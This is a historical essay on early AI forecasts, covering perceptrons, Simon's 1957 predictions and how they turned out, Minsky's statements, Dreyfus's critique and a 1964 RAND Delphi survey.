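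The experimental evidence was Rosenblatt's work on simple shapes, which showed that a network could learn something, but forecasters had to extrapolate enormously from it. Shannon drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts in a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes. He wrote that the largest simulated nerve nets had a few thousand cells at best, and that nobody would know how to connect ten billion circuit elements even if they were available. He thought the research important but expected no spectacular results within ten or twenty years without a breakthrough in the study of the nervous system, and he was right for the full twenty years.

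### Decline and return

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert, both of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines could not do. The usual example of their limits is "exclusive or", which no single threshold unit can compute. *The Perceptron*, an article from the Indian Institute of Science, goes too far in saying that the Mark I could never solve it. The Mark I had a layer of association units, and it could solve the problem if one of them happened to respond only when both inputs were on. But the machine could not train the connections leading into that layer, so it would have the right units only by chance. For harder problems it might need an impossibly large number of them.

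According to a standard textbook that Muehlhauser cites, funding for neural network research soon dwindled to almost nothing. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, on his 43rd birthday. Papert (1988) later wrote that people had read the book as proof that the whole approach was dead, although it had shown "something much less than this" about one class of networks. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, treats the episode as a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened in the late 1980s. In his view, arguments and allies decide such disputes, and evidence alone is never enough.

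Discover's *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* gives a simpler explanation, which is that nobody at the time could work out how to train a network with several layers. The two accounts are compatible, because the technical problem was real and the book's reputation gave people little reason to keep working on it. Rosenblatt had already tried to solve the problem. His 1961 book has a chapter on training the earlier connections, with a section called "Back-Propagating Error Correction Procedures".

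The method that spread in the 1980s has almost the same name, back-propagation. It starts with the error in the network's final answer and works backwards through the layers, calculating how a small change in each connection would affect the error. It then adjusts all the connections slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for many examples.

This method does not work with on-off neurons. Suppose a unit has a threshold of 2 and its inputs add up to 1.4. Strengthening a connection to make the total 1.5 leaves the output at 0, so the calculation does not show whether the change helped. If the unit instead has a smooth response curve, its output might rise from 0.35 to 0.38, and the method can trace the effect to the final answer. Researchers therefore had to give up the all-or-none pulse that had made a neuron look like a switch.

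Networks with many layers, trained in this way, now underlie the leading AI systems, including the language models that have met Turing's forecast.

### Right about the route, or lucky

One reading of this history is that Good and Rosenblatt were right about the method and wrong only about the date. Most of their colleagues were trying to write intelligence down as rules. Good said in 1962 that programming alone might not be enough, and in 1965 he predicted a very large, highly parallel neural network that would learn the meanings of words without a finished theory of meaning. Apart from its radio transmitters, the network he described closely resembles today's language models. A reader's comment on the online essay *The Perceptron Controversy* attributes the delay to hardware. Neural networks need a lot of it working at once, and early computers were affordable because they used very little.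 On this view, even someone who had known about back-propagation in 1960 could not have done much with it.

The resemblance to the brain may instead have been incidental. In the 1960s Howard Campaigne, of the US National Security Agency, compared thinking machines to flying machines. People had dreamed for centuries of imitating birds, and Leonardo da Vinci drew linkages for a moving wing, but successful aeroplanes had rigid wings and engines. The methods that made neural networks work also came largely from outside the study of the brain. The course notes *Historical Context and Timeline* trace them to statistics, to the adaptive filters engineers developed for signals, and to the mathematics of finding a minimum. Back-propagation is an application of calculus, and nobody has shown that the brain learns this way.

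Modern networks have about half of the fifteen features on Good's list: very many units and connections, negative as well as positive influences, parallel activity, units that take part in many different combinations, layers that build up more abstract features, and random connection strengths at the start. They mostly lack the all-or-none pulse, the different types of neuron and the local circuits in which pulses circulate. They also have no real equivalent of the effects of drugs or mental illness. The features that carried over are the more general ones, and a designer who knew nothing about the brain might have chosen several of them for any large machine that had to learn.

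The comparison with the brain seems to deserve some credit, because it kept a few people working on trainable networks when most of the field preferred rules. It helped much less with predicting dates. Good's forecasts depended on when someone would learn to train a network with many layers and when the hardware for it would become cheap. Counting neurons could not help him predict the first, and it helped with the second only if he also knew how fast prices would fall.

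## Forecasts that extrapolated from the first reasoning programs

Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and Marvin Minsky made the most quoted forecasts of this period. They argued from what computer programs could already do and how fast the programs were improving, and made little use of neuron counts. Walter Pitts noticed the difference in March 1955, when he commented on several papers at a computer conference. He said that the other speakers were imitating the nervous system, while Newell preferred to imitate "the hierarchy of final causes traditionally called the mind". A final cause is a purpose, and Newell had designed a chess program that would set goals and then subgoals to achieve them. Pitts expected the two methods to lead to the same result eventually, according to Simon (1997) in *Allen Newell*, a memoir of his colleague.

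### The Dartmouth proposal

In August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues asked, in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, for ten men to spend two months of the following summer studying what they called artificial intelligence. They based the study on the conjecture that people can describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. This was optimistic, but they did not forecast a human-level machine or give a date for one.

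They conceded that existing computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate many of the brain's higher functions. But they wrote that the major obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of those machines, "not lack of machine capacity".

Minsky had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM was using computers to test theories about neurons, and nerve nets were one of the proposal's seven topics. Yet the IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, held only 73,728 binary digits, as Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh point out in *AI prediction case study 1*. Anyone who thought such machines were nearly good enough had to assume that intelligence needs very little of the brain's processing. According to the paper, this assumption was neither obviously wrong nor obviously right at the time.

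It now looks wrong, because capacity was an obstacle as well as programming. The 701 had less than a ten-thousandth of the memory that Turing had asked for just to play the imitation game, and LLaMa-3.1-405B takes up about 90 million times the 701's memory.

### The Logic Theorist and other early programs

Newell worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. In September 1954 he heard Oliver Selfridge describe a running program that learned to recognise letters, and he decided at once to study human thinking by simulating it. By 15 December 1955 he, Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw had designed the Logic Theorist and worked through its steps by hand. It ran on RAND's Johnniac computer in the summer of 1956.

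The Logic Theorist looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell. It started from the theorem and worked backwards towards statements that it already had. One of the book's theorems is that if p implies not-p, then p is false. The proof takes three steps:

1. In the book, "p implies q" is shorthand for "not-p or q", so "p implies not-p" means "not-p or not-p".
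2. The theorem therefore reads: if "not-p or not-p", then not-p.
3. One of the axioms is: if "A or A", then A. Putting not-p in place of A gives the theorem.

If no known statement fitted, the program could take a known statement of the form "X implies the theorem" and try to prove X instead. It chose what to try by rules of thumb, such as preferring statements that resembled what it was trying to prove, which makes it a heuristic program.

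Colton's *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* reports that the Logic Theorist proved 38 of the 52 theorems it received, and that one of its proofs was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's. Russell wrote to Simon that he was willing to believe machines could do everything in deductive logic. A journal rejected an article about the new proof because it listed the program as a co-author.

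In the summer of 1957 Simon and Newell studied a record of one person thinking aloud while solving logic problems. The person compared the present situation with the goal, found a difference, and chose an operation known to reduce differences of that kind. Simon and Newell built the General Problem Solver on this method. The method was not specific to logic, so they could use it in other subjects, and it seemed that one program might eventually handle very many subjects. But for each new subject, the program needed a description of the possible situations, the operations, and the differences each operation reduced.

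Games provided more evidence. Arthur Samuel at IBM had written a checkers program that looked a few moves ahead and scored each position by features such as the number of pieces. It adjusted the importance of each feature as it gained experience. Chess programs could play, but badly. Gobet (2001) acknowledges in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon* that the chess program Newell, Shaw and Simon finished in 1958 never reached a high standard.

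Simon compared human thinking with a computer program, not neurons with switches. In *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein trace this idea to the summer of 1954, when Simon learned to program the IBM 701. Simon agreed that the computer had been crucial, but added that he and Newell had already been thinking of people as processors of information. A forecast based on this comparison could be right even though neurons are not switches, but only if the rest of human thinking resembles a search for a proof.

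### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957, Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) published the speech as their joint work, *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Operations research applies mathematics to management problems, such as scheduling a factory. Simon said the field had solved only "well-structured" problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known and practical method. Most important decisions are "ill-structured", and he said computers could now begin to deal with those too.

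Conversable Economist, an economics blog, reprints the evidence Simon gave. He described the Logic Theorist and Selfridge's work on recognising letters. One computer designed small electric motors, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play chess at a basic level. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music by the rules of Renaissance counterpoint, and a competent judge had told Simon the result was aesthetically interesting. Simon warned that there were still very few successful examples. He then made four predictions for the next ten years, based on these programs and the speed of research.

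| Prediction | Result by November 1967 | Earliest reasonable date |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it | could beat most casual players | 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | no | between 1976 and 2026, depending on the meaning |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | no | 1990s |
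| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about the characteristics of programs | no | partly true from the late 1970s |

Simon added that machines that think, learn and create already existed. In a "visible future", he said, the range of problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". This is the closest he came in the speech to forecasting a human-level machine, and he gave no date.

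He did not show how he arrived at ten years for the other four. He spoke just over three years after Newell heard Selfridge's talk, and the rate of progress over those years, starting from almost nothing, was a poor basis for predicting the next ten.

The mathematician Richard Bellman, also at RAND, attacked the speech within months. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein, he thought it irresponsible to write that machines "think", "learn" and "create" without explaining the words. Simon and Newell replied that they used the words exactly as people use them about humans. Bellman also advised ambitious prophets never to make negative predictions, a rule he called the "Principle of Optimism", which is quoted in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019). Some popular writing was more careful than the speech. Fortune (1958) said only that it now seemed possible that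 a computer would "someday" discover and prove a brand-new theorem.

Simon never withdrew the predictions. In 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him by email where he had published the one about chess (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon 1998). Simon replied that the predictions had nothing to do with the Turing test, and that Rapaport should read the whole article to understand why he and Newell had made them. He called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again, for the same reasons. All four predictions failed on timing, though they have been fairly accurate about what would happen.

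### Chess

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. It did not take his title, but Simon's prediction had made an exception for rules that barred computers from competing. According to Gobet, Simon felt vindicated and said that thirty years instead of ten was a rather small error. It actually took almost forty years, about four times as long as he had predicted.

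Deep Blue's method also counts against the reasoning behind the prediction. Simon had expected programs to win by heuristic search, examining only a few promising moves as a person does, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. Gobet reports that Simon was disappointed that brute force had won.

### An important new theorem

The second prediction is harder to score because the result depends on how three of its words are read. A theorem may be "new" because nobody had thought of the statement, or because nobody had proved it. "Discover" may refer to the statement or to the proof. Mathematicians also disagree about which theorems are "important".

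| Year | Result | Who proposed the statement | Who found the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | a neater proof of an old theorem in logic | Whitehead and Russell | the Logic Theorist |
| 1976 | the four-colour theorem | mathematicians in the nineteenth century | Appel and Haken, with a computer checking about 1,500 cases |
| 1985 | several theorems in plane geometry | Chou and his program | Chou's program |
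| 1996 | Robbins algebras are Boolean | Herbert Robbins | the program EQP, after people and other programs had simplified the question |
| October 2026 | the quasi-Riemann hypothesis | mathematicians | an OpenAI model |
| November 2026 | the Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, in 1859 | Anthropic's Claude, working with Levent Alpöge |

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. The theorem is important, and its proof needed about 1,200 hours of computing, but Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken devised the argument and the computer did the checking. In the Robbins case, a general theorem prover found the decisive proof in about eight days, after mathematicians had failed to settle the question for over sixty years. The result was less important, and people had again supplied the statement to be proved.

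Colton interpreted the prediction strictly, requiring a computer to find both the statement and the proof. He concluded that by 2002 no computer had done this for a theorem that mathematicians considered important. Programs had found interesting conjectures without being able to prove them, and had proved conjectures that came from elsewhere. The geometry theorems came closest, since Chou's program helped to find and prove them, but they attracted little attention.

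Language models changed the position quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* reports that, according to the mathematician Johannes Schmitt, GPT-5 solved an open problem in 2025 with no human input. This met the condition about independence, but the problem was a minor one. The results a year later were clearly important. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026) describes the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, as widely considered the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain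 the checking software and its library certified the proof as correct the next day.

The remaining difficulty is Alpöge's part in the work. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he spent about six weeks on it with Claude, directing the search while Claude proposed and developed arguments. He says that Claude far surpassed him towards the end and that he does not yet understand the whole proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether he can have its $1 million prize for the problem. Its president said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement, may be a better example of independent work, since Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) credits that proof to one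 of OpenAI's models.

Colton's strict reading would exclude both results, because people had proposed the statements. But mathematicians usually give the main credit for a theorem to whoever proves it, and Simon was arguing from a program that proved other people's theorems. The autumn of 2026 therefore seems the fairest date. That is 59 years after the deadline, and the wait was almost seven times as long as Simon predicted.

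*Are mathematicians in jeopardy* (2011), a blog post, gave a much more accurate date, though its argument was much weaker. It imagined an IBM machine claiming a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 22 February 2026, nine months before the real one. It derived the date by supposing that IBM has a breakthrough every fifteen years and six days.

### Music and psychology

The third prediction already had some support, since one judge found the ILLIAC's music interesting. It is also the most loosely worded, because Simon did not say how many critics had to agree. The usual candidate for fulfilling it is a program by the composer David Cope, whose pieces in the styles of Bach and other composers impressed many listeners in the 1990s. Cope gave the program the original scores to work from and chose which of its pieces to release, so the question of human help arises here too. However, in 2019 Acquisition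 Talk counted only the chess prediction as fulfilled and said that nobody listened to music by computers.

The fourth prediction was about psychologists more than about machines. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) wanted a theory that predicts how a person will perform on a given task and explains which processes produce the performance, and they believed a program could be such a theory. Few psychologists took this up before the deadline. Gigerenzer and Goldstein looked through the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, where one might expect early converts, and found that it had still run no simulations of thinking by 1969. In an average week in 1965–66, its computer was in use for 83 hours, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance.

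Simon could not persuade many of his own colleagues either. His ideas gained wider acceptance in the late 1970s, when small computers reached psychology laboratories and psychologists began to describe thinking as computation. This partly fulfilled the second half of the prediction, about qualitative statements. But most theories in psychology did not become programs, and Gobet writes that in his last years Simon was disappointed to see his kind of psychology lose ground to neural networks and then to neuroscience.

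### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960, Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". This is his best-known sentence, and people often quote it alone, as a forecast that machines would replace everyone by 1980. Muehlhauser quotes the surrounding passage, in which Simon was predicting what jobs people would have in twenty years.

Simon used the economic principle of comparative advantage to predict which jobs people would keep. Suppose that in an hour a machine can type 100 letters or advise 4 customers, while a clerk can type 5 letters or advise 2 customers. The machine is better at both, but advising one customer takes it as long as typing 25 letters, while advising one takes the clerk only as long as typing 2.5. If machines are scarce, the machine should type and the clerk should advise. Simon expected people to keep the jobs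 where their disadvantage was smallest, including operating earth-moving equipment and other work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face.

Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant a human-level machine, but the passage only partly supports this. Comparative advantage explains why people would still have work even if machines could do all of it, so it does not weaken the claim about what machines could do. Simon also began the sentence containing that claim with "technologically" and the next with "economically", which suggests that he meant the first claim literally. He was therefore not predicting mass unemployment, but he does seem to have predicted machines with the full range of human abilities by 1980, and he was badly wrong.

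### Minsky in 1961 and 1967

Minsky's own statements in print were less precise. In 1961 he wrote that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence," and he believed that Simon and his colleagues agreed. Minsky was 33 at the time and died in 2016. The word "may" makes it hard to call the statement false, but he described himself as very optimistic.

In a panel discussion the same year, he said that the IBM 704 was solving problems ten times as difficult as those it had solved two or three years earlier. The computer was the same, so the improvement must have come from the programs. He doubted that a 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a man in fairly broad areas, but he thought it was still possible. This takes the Dartmouth view of machine capacity almost to its limit. Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone is 2.9 million times faster than a 704.

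By 1967 Minsky was more definite, and was convinced that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, this means 1992 to 1997. He argued from machines that played games, learned to play them, did non-numerical mathematics and handled some ordinary language, and he treated each as the beginning of a general ability. By 1997 a computer had beaten the world chess champion, but no program could hold an ordinary conversation for long, and machines still could not do most kinds of intellectual work.

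### The disputed quotation in Life magazine

The most extreme forecast attributed to Minsky appeared in Life on 20 November 1970, in an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would be a genius.

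Minsky denied saying it. Muehlhauser collects the evidence from two histories, by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, and from an interview published in 1997. Both historians report that Minsky protested in writing soon after the article appeared, and in the interview he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. He also said that Darrach had described seeing the robot roll down a hall, although nobody had demonstrated it to him.

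The article contains other errors. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He also claimed that the robot could explore the moon for months without instructions, but according to Crevier it could barely navigate a straight corridor.

Some evidence supports Darrach's account. He presented the words as something Minsky had recently told him, and wrote that he had checked the forecast with other researchers, many of whom found it somewhat wishful and said "give us 15 years". But this check is only as reliable as the rest of his article. Minsky's later account of his views is not fully reliable either. He recalled agreeing with John McCarthy that an intelligent system might take four to four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of Minsky saying this before 1981. Muehlhauser also did not find a copy of Minsky's rebuttal.

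The quotation also fits poorly with what Minsky had published three years earlier. He would have had to shorten his forecast from a generation to less than a decade in those three years, when he had little reason to. He may have said something optimistic that Darrach exaggerated. The quotation is too doubtful to count as Minsky's forecast, and the 1967 statement is better evidence of what he believed.

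### From small problems to large ones

Simon and Minsky both assumed that progress from small, formal problems to large, general ones would be fairly smooth. Chess shows why it was not. A player usually has about 30 legal moves, and the opponent about 30 replies, so one move by each side leads to roughly a thousand positions. Every further pair of moves multiplies the number by about a thousand.

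| Moves by each side | Positions | Time at a million positions a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10³ | a thousandth of a second |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 1 second |
| 3 | 10⁹ | 17 minutes |
| 4 | 10¹² | 12 days |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ | 32 years |
| 40 (a full game) | 10¹²⁰ | about 10¹⁰⁶ years |

Because of this combinatorial growth, a computer a thousand times faster (ten doublings of speed) can look only one move further ahead for each side. A program that does well at a depth of two moves may therefore be far from doing well at a depth of five, and researchers cannot tell this from its early success.

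The founders knew about the problem. McCarthy and colleagues wrote in 1955 that trying every possible answer is inefficient, and Simon and Newell developed heuristic programs to avoid doing so. If a rule of thumb picks out the seven most promising moves in each position, looking five moves ahead for each side means examining about 280 million positions (7¹⁰), which takes under five minutes instead of 32 years. But looking ten moves ahead for each side means examining 7²⁰ positions, which takes about 2,500 years. Rules of thumb slow this growth but do not stop it, and they sometimes discard the best move.

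Brute-force chess programs, which examined nearly every move on faster computers, overtook the selective ones. They used alpha-beta, a method that skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. At best, it reduces the number of positions to examine to about the square root, from 10¹⁵ to about 30 million, for example. Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* lists Newell and Simon among the several independent inventors of alpha-beta, so they contributed to the brute-force approach.

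Simon's own definition of an ill-structured problem helps to show a further difficulty outside games. He called a problem ill-structured if it involved words or symbols instead of numbers, if its goal was vague, or if no practicable method of calculation existed. The Logic Theorist dealt with symbols and had no such method to follow, so it was progress on two of these points. But its goal was clear, since it had either found a proof or not, and the rules of logic determined which steps it could take.

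One of Simon's examples of an ill-structured problem was an executive drafting a policy on sick leave. Even with a vocabulary of only a thousand words, there are 10⁶⁰ possible strings of twenty words. No rule comparable to checkmate defines a good policy, and a program cannot easily measure whether a new draft is closer to the goal. Choosing sensibly would require knowledge of illness, employers, money and fairness. Nobody knew how to write all that knowledge down, and proving theorems in logic had not required it.

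Some people saw the gap early, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in 1965, and a 1982 article in Fortune called the mistake the "first-step fallacy". Researchers mostly learned of it from their own work. Muehlhauser quotes Danny Hillis, who recalled that the artificial intelligence laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was growing explosively when he visited as a new student in 1974. A few years later the problems looked more difficult. The laboratory had invented many new principles and methods, but they did not seem to work on larger, more complicated problems.

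Even complete success on a formal problem did not carry over to general ones. Feigenbaum and McCorduck, in a book that Muehlhauser quotes, recall that young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s expected that finding the essence of great chess playing would reveal the core of human intelligence. Deep Blue played chess better than any human but could do nothing else.

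## How many experts at the time shared the optimism

The forecasts that later writers quote, which gave specific dates, came from only a handful of people. Simon, Minsky and Good were prominent and wrote memorably, but their colleagues may not have shared their optimism. Several researchers of equal standing published their doubts, and two surveys from the period recorded what less famous experts expected.

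### Enthusiasts who allowed a century

Edmund Berkeley, who wrote *Giant Brains*, also edited the trade magazine *Computers and Automation*. In his April 1957 editorial, seven months before Simon's speech in Pittsburgh, he listed the machines he expected. One would handle language as intelligently as 60 per cent of human beings, and another would play chess or other games at least as well as nine tenths of human players. Others would help to teach in schools, treat over 90 per cent of cases of mental illness, diagnose nearly all illnesses, and draw up alternative plans for a whole society's production. Berkeley saw "no theoretical barrier" to any of them.

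He had no doubt that these machines would exist, but he thought they would take 50 to 100 years, arriving between 2007 and 2057. His earliest date is forty years after Simon's deadline of 1967, and he asked much less of the chess machine. His latest date is close to Turing's 1952 estimate of at least a century.

An essay reprinted in Creative Computing's *Can Computers Think?* (1977) pointed out that someone can believe thinking machines are possible without expecting them to match people in the near future. Readers of the more excited reports can easily miss this distinction. In Time's *Machines with Experience*, a Dr. Gill described machines that would learn surgery or air traffic control by watching people, take over once they reached the human level, and then far surpass it. This is a claim about what machines could become, and predicting when they would do so requires a separate argument.

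### Pierce and Shannon in 1961

Optimists did not always persuade colleagues who heard them in person. In 1961 John Pierce, executive director of research at Bell Laboratories, admitted that he was no expert on computers and then lectured on the limitations of existing programs. In the discussion that followed, parts of which Muehlhauser reprints, McCarthy objected that Pierce's picture was static and based on the computers of the day. Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted".

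Minsky then offered to bet that an IBM 704 with the right program could read printed letters faster than a human, and that it could eventually do the same with handwriting. Pierce, who made no forecast of his own, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. He added that people enjoy talking about the future because nobody can prove that something will not happen. This was a good reply, since Minsky could not lose a bet with no closing date.

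Claude Shannon, who had taken part in the Dartmouth project, spoke after Pierce. He described a chart on which the mathematician Edward Moore had arranged computer scientists by how closely they thought computers resembled brains. The chart ranged from people who regarded computers as glorified slide rules to people who thought computers were already doing something close to thinking. Moore had placed Shannon slightly on the believers' side of the centre, and Shannon placed Pierce near the middle. Muehlhauser did not know whether a copy survives, but the chart would be the nearest thing to a survey of the field from that year.

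Shannon agreed that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it. But a machine usually runs much more slowly when it imitates another, and the programmer needs a complete description of the other machine. Nobody knew the brain's circuits in detail, or even how its individual components worked.

He also thought computers and brains used very different methods. Like von Neumann, he contrasted the serial computer with the parallel brain, which seemed to mix digital and analog signals. He added that one wrong connection would usually make a computer malfunction, while the brain's local wiring looked rather random and the brain kept working when many parts failed.

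Shannon therefore suspected that recognising patterns and translating languages might require a new type of computer, in which groups of components share each function and no single component has an easily described job. He expected small enough components to be available within a decade, but thought such a machine would be very difficult to invent. Today's neural networks fit his description well, although they run on digital hardware.

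In 1963 he predicted remarkable advances in heuristic programming over the next ten or twenty years, and warned that forecasters are often too conservative because they extend the past in a straight line. His doubts concerned particular problems, such as wiring up ten billion artificial neurons, rather than the whole field. He also expected that really good translation would require a program with some notion of meaning. He thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. McCulloch and von Neumann, who had also compared brains and computers closely, were similarly reluctant to give dates.

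### Thinking machines without a timetable

Other researchers expected thinking machines but planned for a long wait. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a close partnership in which people would set goals and judge results while computers did the routine work. He cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking or problem solving of military significance before 1980. He thought this left about 5 years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

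Simon wrote that same year that by 1980 machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The study group expected far less by then, and Licklider did not rely on even that estimate.

Campaigne, of the National Security Agency, told a conference in 1964 that if people could build a thinking machine, they had to do it as a matter of self-respect, like climbing Everest. But he called it "fatuous" to predict that the chess champion would soon be a machine. He objected to the contest more than to the machine, arguing that a cyclist could also win an Olympic footrace if the rules allowed bicycles. He said a ban on mechanical aids in chess would be a sign that programmers were getting close.

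Campaigne took from Minsky a list of five abilities that any thinking machine would need: search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction. He thought programmers had given respectable demonstrations of all except induction, the ability to reach a general conclusion from particular cases. Nobody knew how a machine could form a model of the world from a sample of it, so he had no basis for predicting when a thinking machine would be built.

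### Taube's argument from logic

Mortimer Taube, a librarian, went further in his 1961 book *Computers and Common Sense* and called thinking machines a myth. His main argument used Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. According to this theorem, any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. The usual argument is that a computer follows such rules, so it can't prove some statements that a person can see are true.

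This argument is weak. To see that the unproved statement is true, a person has to know that the rules are consistent, and people often cannot know this about a complicated system. Muehlhauser adds that the human brain is intelligent without violating the theorem, so a machine might be too. A machine also doesn't have to prove every truth of arithmetic to do an adult's work, since no adult can prove them all.

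Taube made a stronger case about translation. He argued that words in different languages do not correspond one to one, and that choosing between them takes intuition. In 1966 an official committee reported that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that none was expected soon. But apart from citing Gödel's theorem again, Taube gave little reason why a computer could not have something like intuition. He also seemed to argue that machines cannot learn, even though he admitted that programs had learned to play checkers.

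### Dreyfus's case against the early programs

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a much stronger case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in 1965. He began by noting that researchers in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had quickly succeeded at simple tasks, made large claims, and then met unexpected difficulties. Dreyfus thought the early successes were poor evidence, since the first man to climb a tree could have claimed to be making progress towards the moon. He compared the researchers to alchemists, who distilled mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

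Dreyfus also explained why the difficulties might last. A good chess player notices that one part of the board needs attention and only then works out particular moves, rather than running through thousands. People use context to understand an ambiguous sentence, usually without noticing its other meanings. They recognise objects without consciously checking a list of features. If people do not follow explicit rules in these tasks, a programmer may have no rules to write down.

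Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd that shows how serious the problem of ambiguity was. If councilmen refuse a group of women a permit for a demonstration "because they feared violence", "they" means the councilmen. If the refusal is "because they advocated revolution", "they" means the women. The grammar is the same in both cases, so the reader has to know something about councils and revolutions to tell which is meant. Michie, who worked on artificial intelligence at Edinburgh, concluded that a translation program would need this kind of knowledge too.

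In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh judge that Dreyfus was often right for the right reasons. The optimism of 1965 faded, good chess programs were still a long way off, and context and ambiguity proved as troublesome as he had said. But he was wrong to suggest that computers might be near their limit, that nobody could work directly towards building intelligent ones, and that the long-term answer lay in non-digital machines. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching through possible moves, and today's language models can handle ambiguous sentences on digital computers. These models don't rely on explicit rules of meaning written by programmers, so Dreyfus's objection to such rules has held up much better than his objection to digital machines.

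In his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus named four assumptions behind the optimism. One was the "biological assumption" that the brain processes information in separate steps, using something equivalent to on-off switches. He cited evidence that the firing and timing of neurons have an analog side. He was right, but few people in the field still held the assumption by then, and few disputed the point. Refuting it did little to weaken Simon's and Minsky's forecasts, which hardly depended on neurons. His attack on the "psychological assumption", that the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information, threatened those forecasts more. A partly analog brain also does not rule out digital imitation, as Turing had argued in 1950.

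AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus, and according to Muehlhauser, those who did reply often misrepresented him. Papert subtitled his reply "A Budget of Fallacies". In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game to Mac Hack, a chess program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which amused his opponents. The defeat did not refute his argument, because the programs he had described in 1965 were weak. Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by pointing out that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the day. That excuses some of his statements, but his call for non-digital machines is hard to read this way.

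It is less clear that people should have believed Dreyfus at the time. *AI prediction case study 2* points out that he was an outsider who contradicted the experts, and that such outsiders are usually wrong. One reader of the case study objected that Dreyfus always predicted failure and deserved no more credit than a stopped clock. One success is not enough to judge a forecaster by, but Dreyfus also explained in detail what would go wrong, and much of his explanation was right.

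### The RAND survey of 1964

Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) described one of the first large surveys of expert opinion about the future. They approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, including 20 engineers, 14 mathematicians and logicians, 12 economists and five writers. Just over half of the respondents were RAND staff or consultants. Six panels answered questions on topics such as automation, space travel and war.

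They used the Delphi technique, which RAND had developed to keep forceful or famous people from dominating a discussion. The experts answered separately by questionnaire. They then received a summary of the group's answers, with some of the reasons for dissenting, and could change their minds. After four rounds, the panels gave these years for an even chance of each event:

| Event | Panel | Median | Middle half of the answers |
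|---|---|---|---|
| widespread automatic decision-making in management | automation | 1979 | 1977 to 1997 |
| a machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | automation | 1990 | 1984 to 2000 |
| a direct link between brain and computer that extends a person's intelligence | automation | 2010 | 1985 to 2600 |
| the same link | science | 2020 | 1990 to never |

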